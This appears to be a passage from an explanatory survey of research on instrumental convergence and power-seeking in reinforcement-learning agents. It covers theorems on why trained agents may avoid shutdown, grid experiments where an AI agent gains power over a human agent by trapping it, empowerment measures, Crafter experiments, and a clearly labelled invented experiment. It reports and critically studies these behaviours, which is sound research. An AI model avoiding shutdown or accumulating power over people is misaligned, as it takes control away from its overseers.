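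### What reward does during training

In the theorems about optimal policies, every reward matters, whether or not the agent has ever received it. In the world with two doors, for example, a high reward behind the right door makes going right optimal from the start. In training, that reward has no effect on an agent that always goes left. When the agent does receive a reward, the algorithm uses it to adjust the network, making some behaviour more likely. The agent need not come to want reward as a result, or to pursue it in unfamiliar situations.

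This distinction prompted the critical note that Turner added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in 2023. Turner also warned there that the post could damage readers' intuitions about alignment, and described the work on retargetability as a more realistic treatment of reward functions.

One reply is that optimal behaviour is still evidence about algorithms that approach it. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture something similar about any procedure whose choices get ever closer to those of an ideal procedure as it runs for more steps. If the ideal procedure favours the larger set of outcomes under most parameter settings, they expect the approximating procedure to do so too after some finite number of steps, under fairly mild conditions. Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly improves its estimates of each state's value until it finds an optimal policy. The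 starting estimates may be random, but their influence fades over successive steps.

This could work for one finite set of rearrangements, because wherever the ideal procedure strictly favours fruit, the approximate one must eventually do so too. But ties can break in either direction before then, and different reward functions may need very different amounts of time. The conjecture would need conditions to deal with both problems.

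Convergence is a bigger problem in large games. The standard guarantees for reinforcement learning cover algorithms that keep a separate estimate for every state or action and try each one often enough. These guarantees don't generally extend to neural networks, and a table of every possible Crafter world would be too large to store. The reply is therefore persuasive for a small grid but weak for Crafter.

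A weaker version of the argument still holds, because an agent does not have to be nearly optimal to find a policy that beats dying at once. If most goals favour survival by a wide margin, a moderately capable agent pursuing one of them may well discover that surviving is better. But we still need a reason to think that training has given the agent such a goal.

### Goals that fit the training data

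Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the goal an agent learns instead of the reward function used to train it. They assume that this goal can be written as a reward function. The learned reward function may differ from the one used in training, but it must belong to the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in the states it visited during training.

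Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour, and only a level with the coin somewhere else can separate them. (In an experiment by other researchers, the agent ran past the coin to the end.)

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a state it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown, and the others lead elsewhere. They assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from this new one, that no reward is negative, and that the discount factor is high. Their proof swaps rewards, as in the Pac-Man example.

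Suppose that one of the alternatives is a cave to which the agent can keep returning. The discounted number of visits to the cave is

V = P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …

where Pₜ is the probability of being in the cave after t steps. If the agent reaches the cave after 10 steps and stays, V is about 91 at γ = 0.99. If it takes 500 steps to get there, V is only about 0.66, but at γ = 0.999 it rises to about 607. Krakovna and Kramar prove that V grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

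In this setup, shutdown gives its reward only once. If shutdown is worth 10 and each visit to the cave 10 steps away is worth 0.1, the cave is worth about 9.1 in total, so shutdown is better. Swapping the two rewards makes the cave worth about 910 and shutdown 0.1. By the same reasoning, shutdown can't be optimal both before and after the swap for any cave where V is greater than 1, unless both rewards are zero.

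The agent never visited either state in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count the swapped goal as compatible with training too. Each suitable state provides a different swap. If there are n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 such states, that is at least 99 percent. Raising the discount factor can increase n by making more distant states suitable.

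The final conclusion, that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, combines these proofs with several assumptions:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Training gives the agent a goal equivalent to a reward function | Assumed |
| The agent's goal is a random draw from the compatible set | Assumed |
| The new situation is cut off from the training states, with finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards and a high discount factor | Assumed |
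| The agent acts optimally for its goal in the new situation | Assumed |
| Repeated visits can outweigh a single reward for shutdown | Proved |
| Swapping rewards turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that does not | Proved, given the conditions on the new situation |
| At least n in n + 1 compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown | Proved, given those conditions |

The random draw is the least convincing assumption, because it treats training as having no bearing on the rewards of unvisited states. A network that has learned to approach trees on one map will probably approach them on a new map. The two natural candidates in CoinRun are also simple descriptions that cover old and new levels, and neither assigns rewards to unseen states at random. If training favours goals of this kind, a count of all compatible goals may be a poor guide to the one the agent learns.

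The claim that swapped goals remain compatible also has exceptions. If an agent could have reached one of the unvisited states during training, its training behaviour would be suboptimal, in the usual sense, for a goal that places a huge reward there. The argument is safest when the new situation was out of reach throughout training, or when we judge compatibility only by the rewards the agent received. Nonnegative rewards also support the conclusion, because staying active can never lower the agent's total reward. An agent whose goal assigns −1 to every step outside shutdown would do best to shut down immediately.

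Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold. They show that an agent can behave well in training and still have goals that favour avoiding shutdown elsewhere. Their result gives a probability for a real agent only if the assumption of a random draw is roughly true.

### When an agent that shuts down stays that way

In a wholly new situation, almost any behaviour may be compatible with what the agent did before. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that shuts down will still do so when its world changes only slightly. Shutdown here means entering a set of "safe" states that the agent can never leave.

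Their result for capable agents covers every policy close enough to optimal. By their measure, two worlds are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other where the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. For example, suppose every policy within 0.2 of the optimal value in one world reaches shutdown in at most 50 steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar world, every policy within 0.1 of the optimal value reaches it in at most 51 steps on average.

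A further condition is that no other state in the new world closely resembles shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show why with a state in which the agent "plays dead". This state is almost exactly like shutdown, except that the agent has a small probability of leaving it at each step. If that probability is one in a thousand, the agent will lie still for about 1,000 steps on average and then carry on. If the agent's old routes to shutdown lead to this state instead, the change to the world can be arbitrarily small, yet no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down.

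Gunter and colleagues also cover a fixed policy, such as a language model, whose choices change smoothly with its inputs. This result needs no reward function. They prove that a small enough change in the inputs or in the world's transitions can't cause a sudden drop in the probability of eventually shutting down. The drop per unit of change is less than

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states

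where λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to wander for a long time before shutting down. With one safe state, the bound is 110 at λ = 0.9 and 10,100 at λ = 0.99. A change of 0.001 could thus lower the probability by up to 0.11 in the first case, provided it is small enough for the theorem to apply. In the second, the formula gives a possible drop of more than 1, which is no guarantee at all.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. Their definition of safety is also lenient, since an agent can resist shutdown for a while, or do damage, before it shuts down and still count as safe. Adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent safe by the definition used for nearly optimal policies, even if shutdown took a million steps on average.

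## How could one tell that a trained agent seeks power?

The theorems don't settle what any particular agent has learned, so researchers need something to measure. In a very small world they can measure POWER itself, because a computer can find the best policy for each reward function. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and two earlier posts did this for grids and mazes of 9 to 220 cells.

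### POWER on small grids

In the simplest experiments, one agent on a grid can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Harris and Suo gave each cell a random reward between 0 and 1, computed the best policy for those rewards, and recorded how much that policy would earn from each cell. They repeated this with new random rewards and averaged the results using the formula of Turner and colleagues. The resulting value, a cell's POWER, measures how good a starting point the cell is for an agent that doesn't know its goal yet.

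For a very short-sighted agent, we can check the pattern by hand. Only the next step matters, so POWER is roughly the expected best reward among the cells the agent can occupy next. In a dead end, the agent can stay or turn back, so its POWER is about 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random rewards. A corridor cell has three options and a POWER of about 3/4, and a three-way junction has four options and a POWER of about 4/5. Harris reported this ordering in a 31-cell maze at γ = 0.01, where junctions had about the same POWER regardless of location.

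At γ = 0.99, POWER instead peaked in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Two junctions can offer the same number of next moves but differ in their distance from other cells. From one junction in the maze, the bottom right corner was at least ten steps away, while from another every cell was within seven. POWER shifted in the same way on the 220-cell grid. Because POWER rises everywhere as the horizon lengthens, the finding is about which cells have the most POWER relative to the others. If far-sighted agents with different goals benefit from the same few places, they have more reason to compete for them.

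All these values describe optimal play by an agent that already knows the map and the rewards. A high score for a central junction therefore shows that the junction is useful, but not that a trained agent would go there.

Harris suggested recording an agent's route and plotting the POWER of each state along it. He expects POWER to rise as the agent moves to a junction and fall as it heads to its goal. However, an agent walking straight to its goal would often produce the same rise and fall, because central cells lie on many of the shortest routes through a maze. A detour through a high-POWER cell would be better evidence of power-seeking.

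### Two agents with unrelated goals

The two-agent experiments put agent H, which represents a human, and agent A, which represents a powerful AI, on the same map. H first learns the best policy for its own rewards while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policy and compute A's best response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate each agent's POWER for every combination of the two agents' positions. The 31-cell maze has 961 such combinations.

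When the two agents, H and A, had unrelated goals, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. At γ = 0.1, the correlation between their POWERs was −0.54. For example, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was beside it in a corridor, and 0.653 when A was at a junction, where A had more options. When their goals were identical, the correlation was 1. Harris and Suo call the negative correlation "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

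A's position mattered to H even though the agents in this experiment could pass through each other. According to a footnote, each combination of positions has its own random reward, so H faces a new set of rewards whenever A moves. If each agent had cared only about its own position, A could not have affected H, and they would not have competed. Whether unrelated goals lead to competition here therefore depends heavily on whether those goals involve the other agent's position.

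Harris and Suo then added a physical interaction by forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell. The correlations were:

| Discount factor | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents became less opposed because they now shared an interest in keeping apart. When two agents are adjacent, each blocks one of the other's moves, and H's POWER beside A fell from 0.680 to 0.640.

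Far-sighted agents became more opposed. A's POWER was highest when H was inside the maze's dead-end corridor and A was two steps from being able to shut it in, so the corridor's geometry gave A power over H. Harris and Suo noticed that this effect appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they don't show the data. Harris adds that A did better to keep the option of blocking the corridor than to use it, since standing in the corridor's mouth would reduce A's own options.

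Harris calls the results of the series "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". They support only part of that thesis, that some positions are useful for many goals. H also never adapts to A, which makes A's advantage larger than it would be if both were learning. Harris and Suo call their conclusions anecdotal, drawn from a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran.

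Gladstone AI, the company where they did this work, released the code as POWERplay in October 2022. POWERplay estimates the POWER of states in an MDP, for one agent or for certain two-agent settings, and lets users design their own worlds. For instance, a user could add a death state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns and see how the agent's POWER declines with age.

### Why this doesn't work in Craftax

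A maze with 961 joint states needs a table of 961 values for each pair of reward functions. No such table is possible for Craftax, and training can only approximate it. Drawing 1,000 reward functions and training an agent on each for a billion steps would take a trillion steps, and the policies would still fall short of optimal. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* examines an agent that collected a diamond in only 35 percent of episodes after training on Craftax-Classic for ten billion steps.

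Averaging the rewards of trained agents would give a lower bound on POWER, but it would underestimate some states more than others. If the agents can't mine iron, having a stone pickaxe near an iron deposit adds nothing to their average reward, even though a better player would gain a lot from it. The estimate could therefore rank two states in the wrong order.

Random rewards are also a problem in a world this large, because an agent almost never sees the same state twice and so couldn't learn from a separate reward for each one. Researchers have to use goals they can describe, such as "hold a piece of iron", and the result then depends on which goals they list. Partial observability is another complication, because POWER is defined on the full state of the world and the agent sees only a small part of it.

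### Empowerment

The best-known substitute is empowerment, an information measure of how much an agent's choices can affect its future states. In its original form, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of actions of fixed length, S′ is the state at the end of it, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions at random. I is the mutual information between the two, which is the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. The unit is the bit.

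*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a discrete world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In the two-door world, an agent at the hub can reach three states in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At L it is 0 bits, because nothing the agent does makes a difference. Variety alone doesn't give an agent empowerment. If zombies wander at random around a player who can't influence them, the future is uncertain, but the player's actions carry no information about it.

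Doubling the number of reachable states always adds one bit of empowerment, whereas POWER levels off as the number of options grows. More importantly, empowerment ignores rewards. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that in finite worlds, higher empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward function, provided that the possible reward functions are spread evenly in all directions. When they aren't, high empowerment may offer no such advantage. For example, a player who can place or remove a stone on each of ten squares can make 1,024 patterns, which amounts to 10 bits of empowerment, but the patterns are worthless if every possible goal is about iron.

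Calculating empowerment exactly is practical only in small worlds. Crafter's 17 actions allow about 1.4 million sequences of five steps and 2 trillion of ten. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested an approximation that works from images. In worlds of at most 400 states, its map of high and low empowerment matched the exact one, but nobody can make the same check in Craftax because it is too large for exact calculation.

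Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, have since estimated empowerment in Craftax-Classic, where the agent's observation is 1,345 numbers. Their method trains a collection of skills, each a policy with its own label. The agent runs a randomly chosen skill from some state, and a classifier predicts the skill's label from that state and a later one. More accurate predictions indicate that the choice of skill has more effect on the future, and this gives an approximate lower bound on empowerment. The bound is low wherever the agent lacks skills, so it has the same bias as an average over trained agents.

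Ji, Lin and colleagues also had to decide which effects to count. They counted only effects on the inventory, because otherwise an agent could score well by finely controlling its own thirst. This is sensible, but it makes wood and stone count by design. They then trained agents to seek states with high empowerment. Having options was therefore these agents' assigned goal, so their behaviour can't show that agents with other goals would gather resources as a means.

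Empowerment describes a state, not what an agent will do there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it depends on the state, the world's dynamics and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly explains that the maximum in the formula is a device for scoring the state. A related quantity, effective empowerment, does depend on behaviour, since it measures how much influence a given set of policies exerts. Ji, Levine and colleagues compare the two quantities to a hiker who stays on a peak with many trails leading down and one who sets off along a trail. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment under an agent's own policy, from records of what the agent did. But an agent can have a lot of influence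 without having sought it.

### Counting behaviour and probing values

Counting what agents do is more direct. A researcher trains agents on several goals and counts how often each one collects wood, makes a pickaxe or visits a cave. The researcher doesn't need an overall score for power. This is an advantage because, as Tarsney concludes, an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. For example, it's unclear whether a player with wood but no food has more power than one with food but no wood.

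Another approach is to examine the value function, a network that many algorithms train alongside the policy to predict future reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* edits one part of what the agent observes and records how the prediction changes. In one test, the network had learned that a diamond is valuable only to a player equipped to mine it. In 95.6 percent of the 3,483 states tested, it predicted more reward with a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe in the inventory than with either or both missing.

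The same network shows why such predictions don't measure POWER. When the researchers replaced an early inventory with a fuller one from later in the same episode, the prediction fell in both an early scene and a late one in 89.1 percent of 10,000 episodes. Crafter rewards each achievement only once, so a full inventory is a sign that little reward remains. If we read the prediction as POWER, we would conclude that tools make the player less powerful. Averaging over value functions for many different goals would come closer to measuring POWER.

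### Four tests of learned convergence

No single measurement can show that agents pursue a means because it is useful. The evidence is much stronger if the behaviour appears under many goals, exceeds what the current goal requires, becomes less common when the means stops being useful, and occurs in agents that can reach their goals.

Testing many goals requires a reward function that gives reward only for reaching the goal, not for collecting wood or tools along the way. The counts of wood and tools also need a baseline, since an agent pressing random buttons will sometimes collect wood. Training a separate agent for each goal gives the cleanest comparison. A goal-conditioned agent uses one network for all its goals, so it might gather wood on its way to a drink because wood helped with other goals.

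An agent that collects only the wood it needs has learned an instrumental goal, but it hasn't sought options beyond its task. To detect a surplus, the researcher has to know how much the goal requires and how much is a reasonable reserve against accidents. One way is to remove the danger that would justify a reserve, retrain the agent, and see whether the surplus disappears. The researcher also has to check whether the reward function directly rewards the excess behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but stayed at the top indefinitely. The goal didn't require staying there, but the agent had trained on a learned reward function that rewarded it for being there.

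The best test of why agents pursue a means to a goal is to make that means useless. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko did this with language-model agents doing office-style computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. The researchers say this shows sensitivity to usefulness, but that behaviour alone can't confirm a motive. In a game, a researcher can also retrain agents from scratch with the means made useless, which tests whether its usefulness caused them to learn the behaviour.

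The agent's competence matters to the test because an unskilled agent may ignore something useful or gather it aimlessly. The Craftax-Classic agent described above collected iron in 0.9 percent of episodes after 10 million steps of training and 76.5 percent after 100 million, so a study at the earlier point would have found almost no interest in iron. Testing at only one stage of training can also mislead. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning and found that its rate of instrumental behaviour on one benchmark rose from 25.0 to 46.1 percent, then fell to 11.8 percent.

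### An invented example: eight goals and useless wood

The following experiment and its numbers are invented. It uses a game like Crafter with two materials, wood and clay, which are equally common and easy to gather. In the normal world, a table takes three pieces of wood and a pickaxe takes one, the pickaxe can dig anything, and clay has no use. In a copy of that world, tables and pickaxes require clay instead, and wood has no use. The copy needs this substitute because most goals would be impossible without it, and agents might then ignore wood just because they had learned nothing.

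Six goals require a pickaxe: holding stone, coal, iron or a diamond, building a stone shelter, and tunnelling into a sealed cave. The other two are drinking from a lake and eating a cow. The experimenter trains five agents on each goal in each world, 80 in total, and rewards them only for reaching the goal. Each agent then plays 200 new maps. An agent that acts at random collects 0.5 pieces of wood per episode.

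The table gives four possible results for the pickaxe goals. The wood columns show the average number of pieces an agent collects per episode. The success rate is the same in both worlds.

| Result | Wood, normal world | Wood, copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough | 4.4 | 0.6 | 92% |
| Useful surplus | 9.0 | 0.6 | 92% |
| Indiscriminate | 9.0 | 8.5 | 92% |
| Unskilled | 0.7 | 0.6 | 6% |

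"Just enough" would be good evidence of learned convergence, because agents with six different goals would have learned to gather wood only where it was useful. The agents take about the four pieces they need, so they show no sign of excess.

"Useful surplus" would show that agents learn to gather more than twice the wood the recipes require, but only where wood is usable. The extra pieces might be a reserve for replacing a table that is too far away to return to. If the experimenter let agents carry their tables and the average dropped to 4.4 after retraining, this explanation would be right. If the average stayed at 9.0, it would be more plausible that the agents gather more than they need.

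In the "indiscriminate" case, usefulness could account for at most about half a piece of the nine pieces of wood. Agents might gather the rest because trees block the way to everything else, or because chopping takes so little time that training never discourages it. All six kinds of agent gather wood, but none does so mainly because it helps, so breadth across goals would be misleading here.

An "unskilled" result would leave the question open. The agents ignore wood, but they also fail at their goals, and with more training they might show any of the other results.

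The drinking and eating goals are a further check, since agents trained on them should stay near 0.5 pieces of wood in both worlds. If they averaged 5 in the normal world and 0.5 in the copy, wood would probably have a use the experimenter had missed, such as building a table to block a zombie. The experimenter should also report each goal separately, because an average of 9.0 could come from one goal at 34 pieces and five at 4. That would be an oddity of one task rather than a convergent surplus.

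A different version moves agents from the normal world into the copy without retraining them. If they still gather nine pieces of wood there, they may have a fixed habit, or they may not have noticed that wood no longer works, since tables never failed during their training. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could train agents in both worlds, with grass of a different colour in each. An agent that still collected nine pieces in the world where wood is useless would be doing so despite having had the chance to learn the difference.

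## Do agents learn to gather resources whatever their goal?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment like the one with wood and clay. Researchers have trained agents on hundreds of goals in one procedurally generated world, but they studied how many goals an agent could learn, not what it collected. The evidence on gathering therefore comes from experiments with other purposes. For each one, we have to ask whether agents gathered materials because the experimenters rewarded it, because the task required it, or because materials help with many things.

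### One agent, hundreds of goals

The closest thing to a direct test is the goal-conditioned agent that Matthews and colleagues trained in 2026. The agent receives a goal in each episode, and its reward depends only on that goal. The goals include holding a certain amount of an item, standing next to a particular block or creature, owning a tool and reaching a dungeon level. Many of them are mutually exclusive, and they call for play as different as growing a plant and reaching the fifth level of the dungeon.

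Success rates alone give some evidence about gathering. One of the goals is to own a stone pickaxe, and the only way to get one is to chop wood, place a table, make a wood pickaxe and dig stone. An agent that reaches this goal must have taken all of these steps, even though the goal gives no reward for them. One version of the agent did well on hard goals without doing worse on easy ones, which is good evidence that an agent can learn to gather what its task needs.

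Chopping trees for other goals is weaker evidence that the agent discovered the value of wood by itself, because holding wood is also one of the 136 goals in Craftax-Classic, and the agent practises it directly in other episodes. LEO, the method Matthews and colleagues introduced, also uses each step of experience to update the agent's estimates for every goal. If the agent chops a tree on its way to a cow, LEO uses that step to improve its estimate for "hold one piece of wood". An experimenter could test how much this matters by removing every goal about wood from the training set and checking whether the agent still learned to chop trees for other goals.

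A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent gathers more than it needs, since an agent that makes its pickaxe with ten pieces of wood to spare scores the same as one with none left. Tests with goals that don't require wood would be more informative. If an agent often chopped trees when its goal was to stand beside a cow, it might have a general tendency to gather resources, or its goals might be interfering with each other inside the shared network.

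Matthews and colleagues found a kind of interference. A LEO network has to produce estimates for all the goals before one is selected, and on some easy goals it did worse than a network that receives the goal from the start. Comparing how much unneeded wood each type of network collects would help distinguish a general tendency to gather resources from a side effect of sharing.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) later studied the curriculum, the order in which an agent practises its tasks, using 256 goals in Craftax, each described in text. A common approach is to have the agent practise the tasks it has recently been getting better at. This doesn't account for the fact that learning to chop wood makes it easier to learn to build a pickaxe later.

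To correct this, Pappalardo and colleagues had a language model estimate, before training, how much learning each task would help with each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. A task's "downstream potential" adds up the benefits to all the goals that the agent hasn't yet mastered. The benefit to each goal is

importance of the goal × κⁿ × the product of the n links leading to it

where κ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of longer chains. If several chains lead to the same goal, only the strongest counts. Suppose the model rates the link from wood to a pickaxe at 0.9 and the link from a pickaxe to stone at 0.8, and κ is 0.9. Collecting stone, if its importance is 1, then adds 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58, to the potential of collecting wood.

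This resembles instrumental convergence at the level of skills, because a skill scores highly if it helps with many goals. But the score measures how useful a skill is to learn, which can differ from how useful it is in a given episode. An agent might benefit greatly from practising with an axe early in training and still have no reason to chop a tree when its goal is to drink.

When agents were trained to learn one particular goal, the new curriculum made substantial progress in cases where the common approach made little or none. Across all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to the game's basic actions and larger for one that could also use behaviours it had already learned. We would expect this if skills such as gathering wood serve many goals and an agent benefits from reusing them. However, the gains were in how well agents learned their goals, so they are better evidence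 that gathering is useful than that agents gather whatever their goal.

### Gathering under Crafter's standard reward

Most Crafter agents train on the standard reward function, which includes 22 achievements. Seven are for collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling or water. Six are for making tools, and four are for placing a table, a furnace, a stone or a plant. The other five are for eating a cow, eating a plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton and waking up.

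An agent earns a point for only the first piece of wood it collects in each episode, so collecting one piece is no evidence of convergence. Collecting more is more informative, because later pieces earn no reward of their own. The table and all six tools require wood, so a player who makes all of them needs at least seven pieces, at least six of which are unrewarded.

The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* learned to collect enough wood for a table and six tools, well past the point where wood itself earned reward. After ten billion steps of training, it placed a table and made all four wood and stone tools in every recorded episode. It made an iron sword in 98.3 percent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 96.6 percent, so it must have made the full set in at least 94.9 percent. The task required the extra wood, however, and results from a single reward function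 can't show what agents with other goals would do.

An agent that Hafner trained on the standard reward for 50 million steps behaved in more elaborate ways. It used DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it. The agent dug tunnel systems, built bridges across lakes and blocked skeletons' arrows with stones. At night it hid from zombies in caves, including some it dug itself and closed with stones. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit.

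The reward function gives no points for building a bridge or a shelter, and only the first stone placed earns a point, so the agent was using stone as a means to an end. Still, each of these structures had an obvious benefit under the standard reward. A sealed cave protects the agent from losing health, which would subtract 0.1 points per point of health, and lets it sleep safely and collect a point for waking up. A bridge may lead to materials on the other side.

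The plantations come closest to a surplus, since one sapling would be enough to earn the points for collecting, planting and eating. Hafner sees them as a way to secure a steady supply of food. Extra saplings also make it more likely that at least one survives until it bears fruit, so planting several may just be a precaution. Hafner describes these behaviours qualitatively, and the evidence is stronger for what the agent could do than for how often it did it or how much it stockpiled.

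### What an agent's predictions reveal about its inventory

As the inventory swaps showed, the agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* mostly predicted less reward when it held more materials. We might expect the opposite from an agent that treated materials as good to have in general. Its prediction also generally fell when the researchers started from an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn. The agent has no memory of which achievements it has already collected, so it uses its inventory as a sign of progress.

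The prediction leaves out points the agent has already received, so a drop after it collects wood doesn't mean that it would rather be without wood. If the agent expects 10 more points before it chops its first tree and 9 afterwards, the difference is the point it just earned, and its expected total hasn't changed. The result still counts against the idea that this network treats a larger stock as good in itself.

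An item could still raise the predicted value when it had an immediate use. The researchers examined 6,567 states from just before the agent first collected iron in an episode, and varied whether iron was in view and whether the agent had a stone pickaxe. In 87.67 percent of these states, the predicted value was highest when both were present. The pattern did not hold for stone, which is everywhere in the game. A scene with stone and a wood pickaxe typically had a lower predicted value than the same scene without the pickaxe, apparently because the pickaxe was also a sign of progress.

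The value of food and water depended on how much the agent needed them. The researchers measured how much a visible lake added to the predicted reward at different levels of thirst and health. In 82.25 percent of the states tested, the lake added the most when the agent was both out of water and low on health. The corresponding figure for cows was 83.24 percent. An agent whose goal was to gather as much as possible of everything would show this pattern less clearly.

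The same agent often stopped looking after itself. In 69.0 percent of 10,000 episodes, it ended the game by walking into lava. Just before it did so, its food, water or energy had fallen to 2 or below out of 9 in 99.2 percent of those episodes, though its health was still full in 57.2 percent. Dying in lava did not reduce its reward in this version of the game, whereas starving would have reduced it by 0.1 for each point of health lost.

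Of the episodes in which the agent hadn't found a diamond, 64.2 percent also ended in lava, so it hadn't simply run out of things to do. The discount factor of 0.99 probably explains part of this. In one episode, the agent had earned almost every other achievement by step 300 and then found a diamond at step 610. Even if the agent had been certain of finding it, at step 300 that diamond was worth only 0.99³¹⁰, or about 0.04 points, which is less than half the 0.1 points it would lose immediately by losing one point of health. Regaining the health later doesn't fully make up for the loss. A point lost now and regained 20 steps later has a total value of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.02.

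The researchers then trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying. This agent didn't walk into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants significantly more often than the original. So staying alive and well supplied would have helped the original agent with its remaining achievements, but it hadn't learned to do so. We can't tell how common this failure is, because there was only one training run for each reward function. Still, the result shows that a skilled agent can neglect food and water even when it has something left to achieve.

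### Agents that are rewarded only for exploring

Another way to look for gathering is to remove the reward for achievements. Hafner trained two kinds of agent with no task reward. RND seeks out unfamiliar observations, which it identifies by a second network's poor predictions about them. Plan2Explore learns a model of the world and plans to reach states that it expects to learn from. The table shows how often each agent unlocked selected achievements during a million steps of training, with a random agent for comparison.

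| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% |

Both exploring agents collected wood about twice as often as an agent pressing random buttons, and made a wood pickaxe around ten times as often. But they collected fewer saplings than the random agent, which suggests that exploration had not taught them to gather whatever they could.

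The increase in wood is also hard to interpret as instrumental. An agent sees its inventory as part of the game, so picking up a new kind of item changes what it observes. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar observations can therefore be rewarded directly for collecting wood, even if it never uses it. The near absence of stone and iron is weak evidence about these agents' goals, because the agents hardly ever had the tools to mine either. Even the agents that Hafner trained with the standard reward collected no iron in a million steps.

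Exploring agents have since become more capable. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) tested C-TeC in Craftax-Classic, again without any task reward. C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND, two other exploration methods and random actions, and it worked best when the agent had a memory. According to Ji, Lin and colleagues, it reached about 5.5 of the 22 achievements. Because these include sleeping, drinking and fighting as well as gathering, the total is better evidence of general skill than of interest in resources.

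### Agents trained to seek empowerment

Ji, Lin and colleagues went further by training agents to seek states with high empowerment. Their method uses two policies, which take turns within each episode. In Craftax-Classic, the first one plays for 100 steps and tries to get the agent into a good position. The second then plays for 900 steps, carrying out a skill chosen at random. The two policies learn together:

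1. The skill policy earns more reward when a classifier can identify its skill more easily from changes in the inventory, so different skills come to have different effects.
2. The method averages the reward that the skill policy expects over eight random skills. This gives an estimate of how much the agent could do from its current state.
3. The first policy receives that estimate as its reward, so it learns to reach states from which the skills can have many different effects.

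If a player has an empty inventory and no materials nearby, its inventory stays empty whichever skill it uses, so the classifier can only guess the skill. If the player has some wood, one skill can make a sword, another can place a table and a third can keep the wood, so the classifier can tell them apart. Eight equally likely skills that the classifier could always tell apart would be worth log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The actual skills vary continuously, but the same principle applies, so the first policy has an incentive to collect wood.

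After a billion steps, the agents consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. The first policy learned to collect materials such as wood and saplings, and its estimated empowerment rose as it did. In one episode, it collected wood, built a table and made a wood sword before the switch. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace and defeat an enemy.

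Ji, Lin and colleagues also describe an agent that, early in training, built a "house" out of plants and crafting tables as a defence against enemies. Other agents learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. Both behaviours make sense for an agent that seeks empowerment, because a dead player can't affect anything.

The researchers describe the first policy as accruing power and the skills as spending it. The pattern resembles an agent that heads for the hub in the two-door world and then chooses an exit. But the researchers fixed the switch at 100 steps, so the agent doesn't decide when it has gathered enough power. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have kept gathering power after it stopped being useful.

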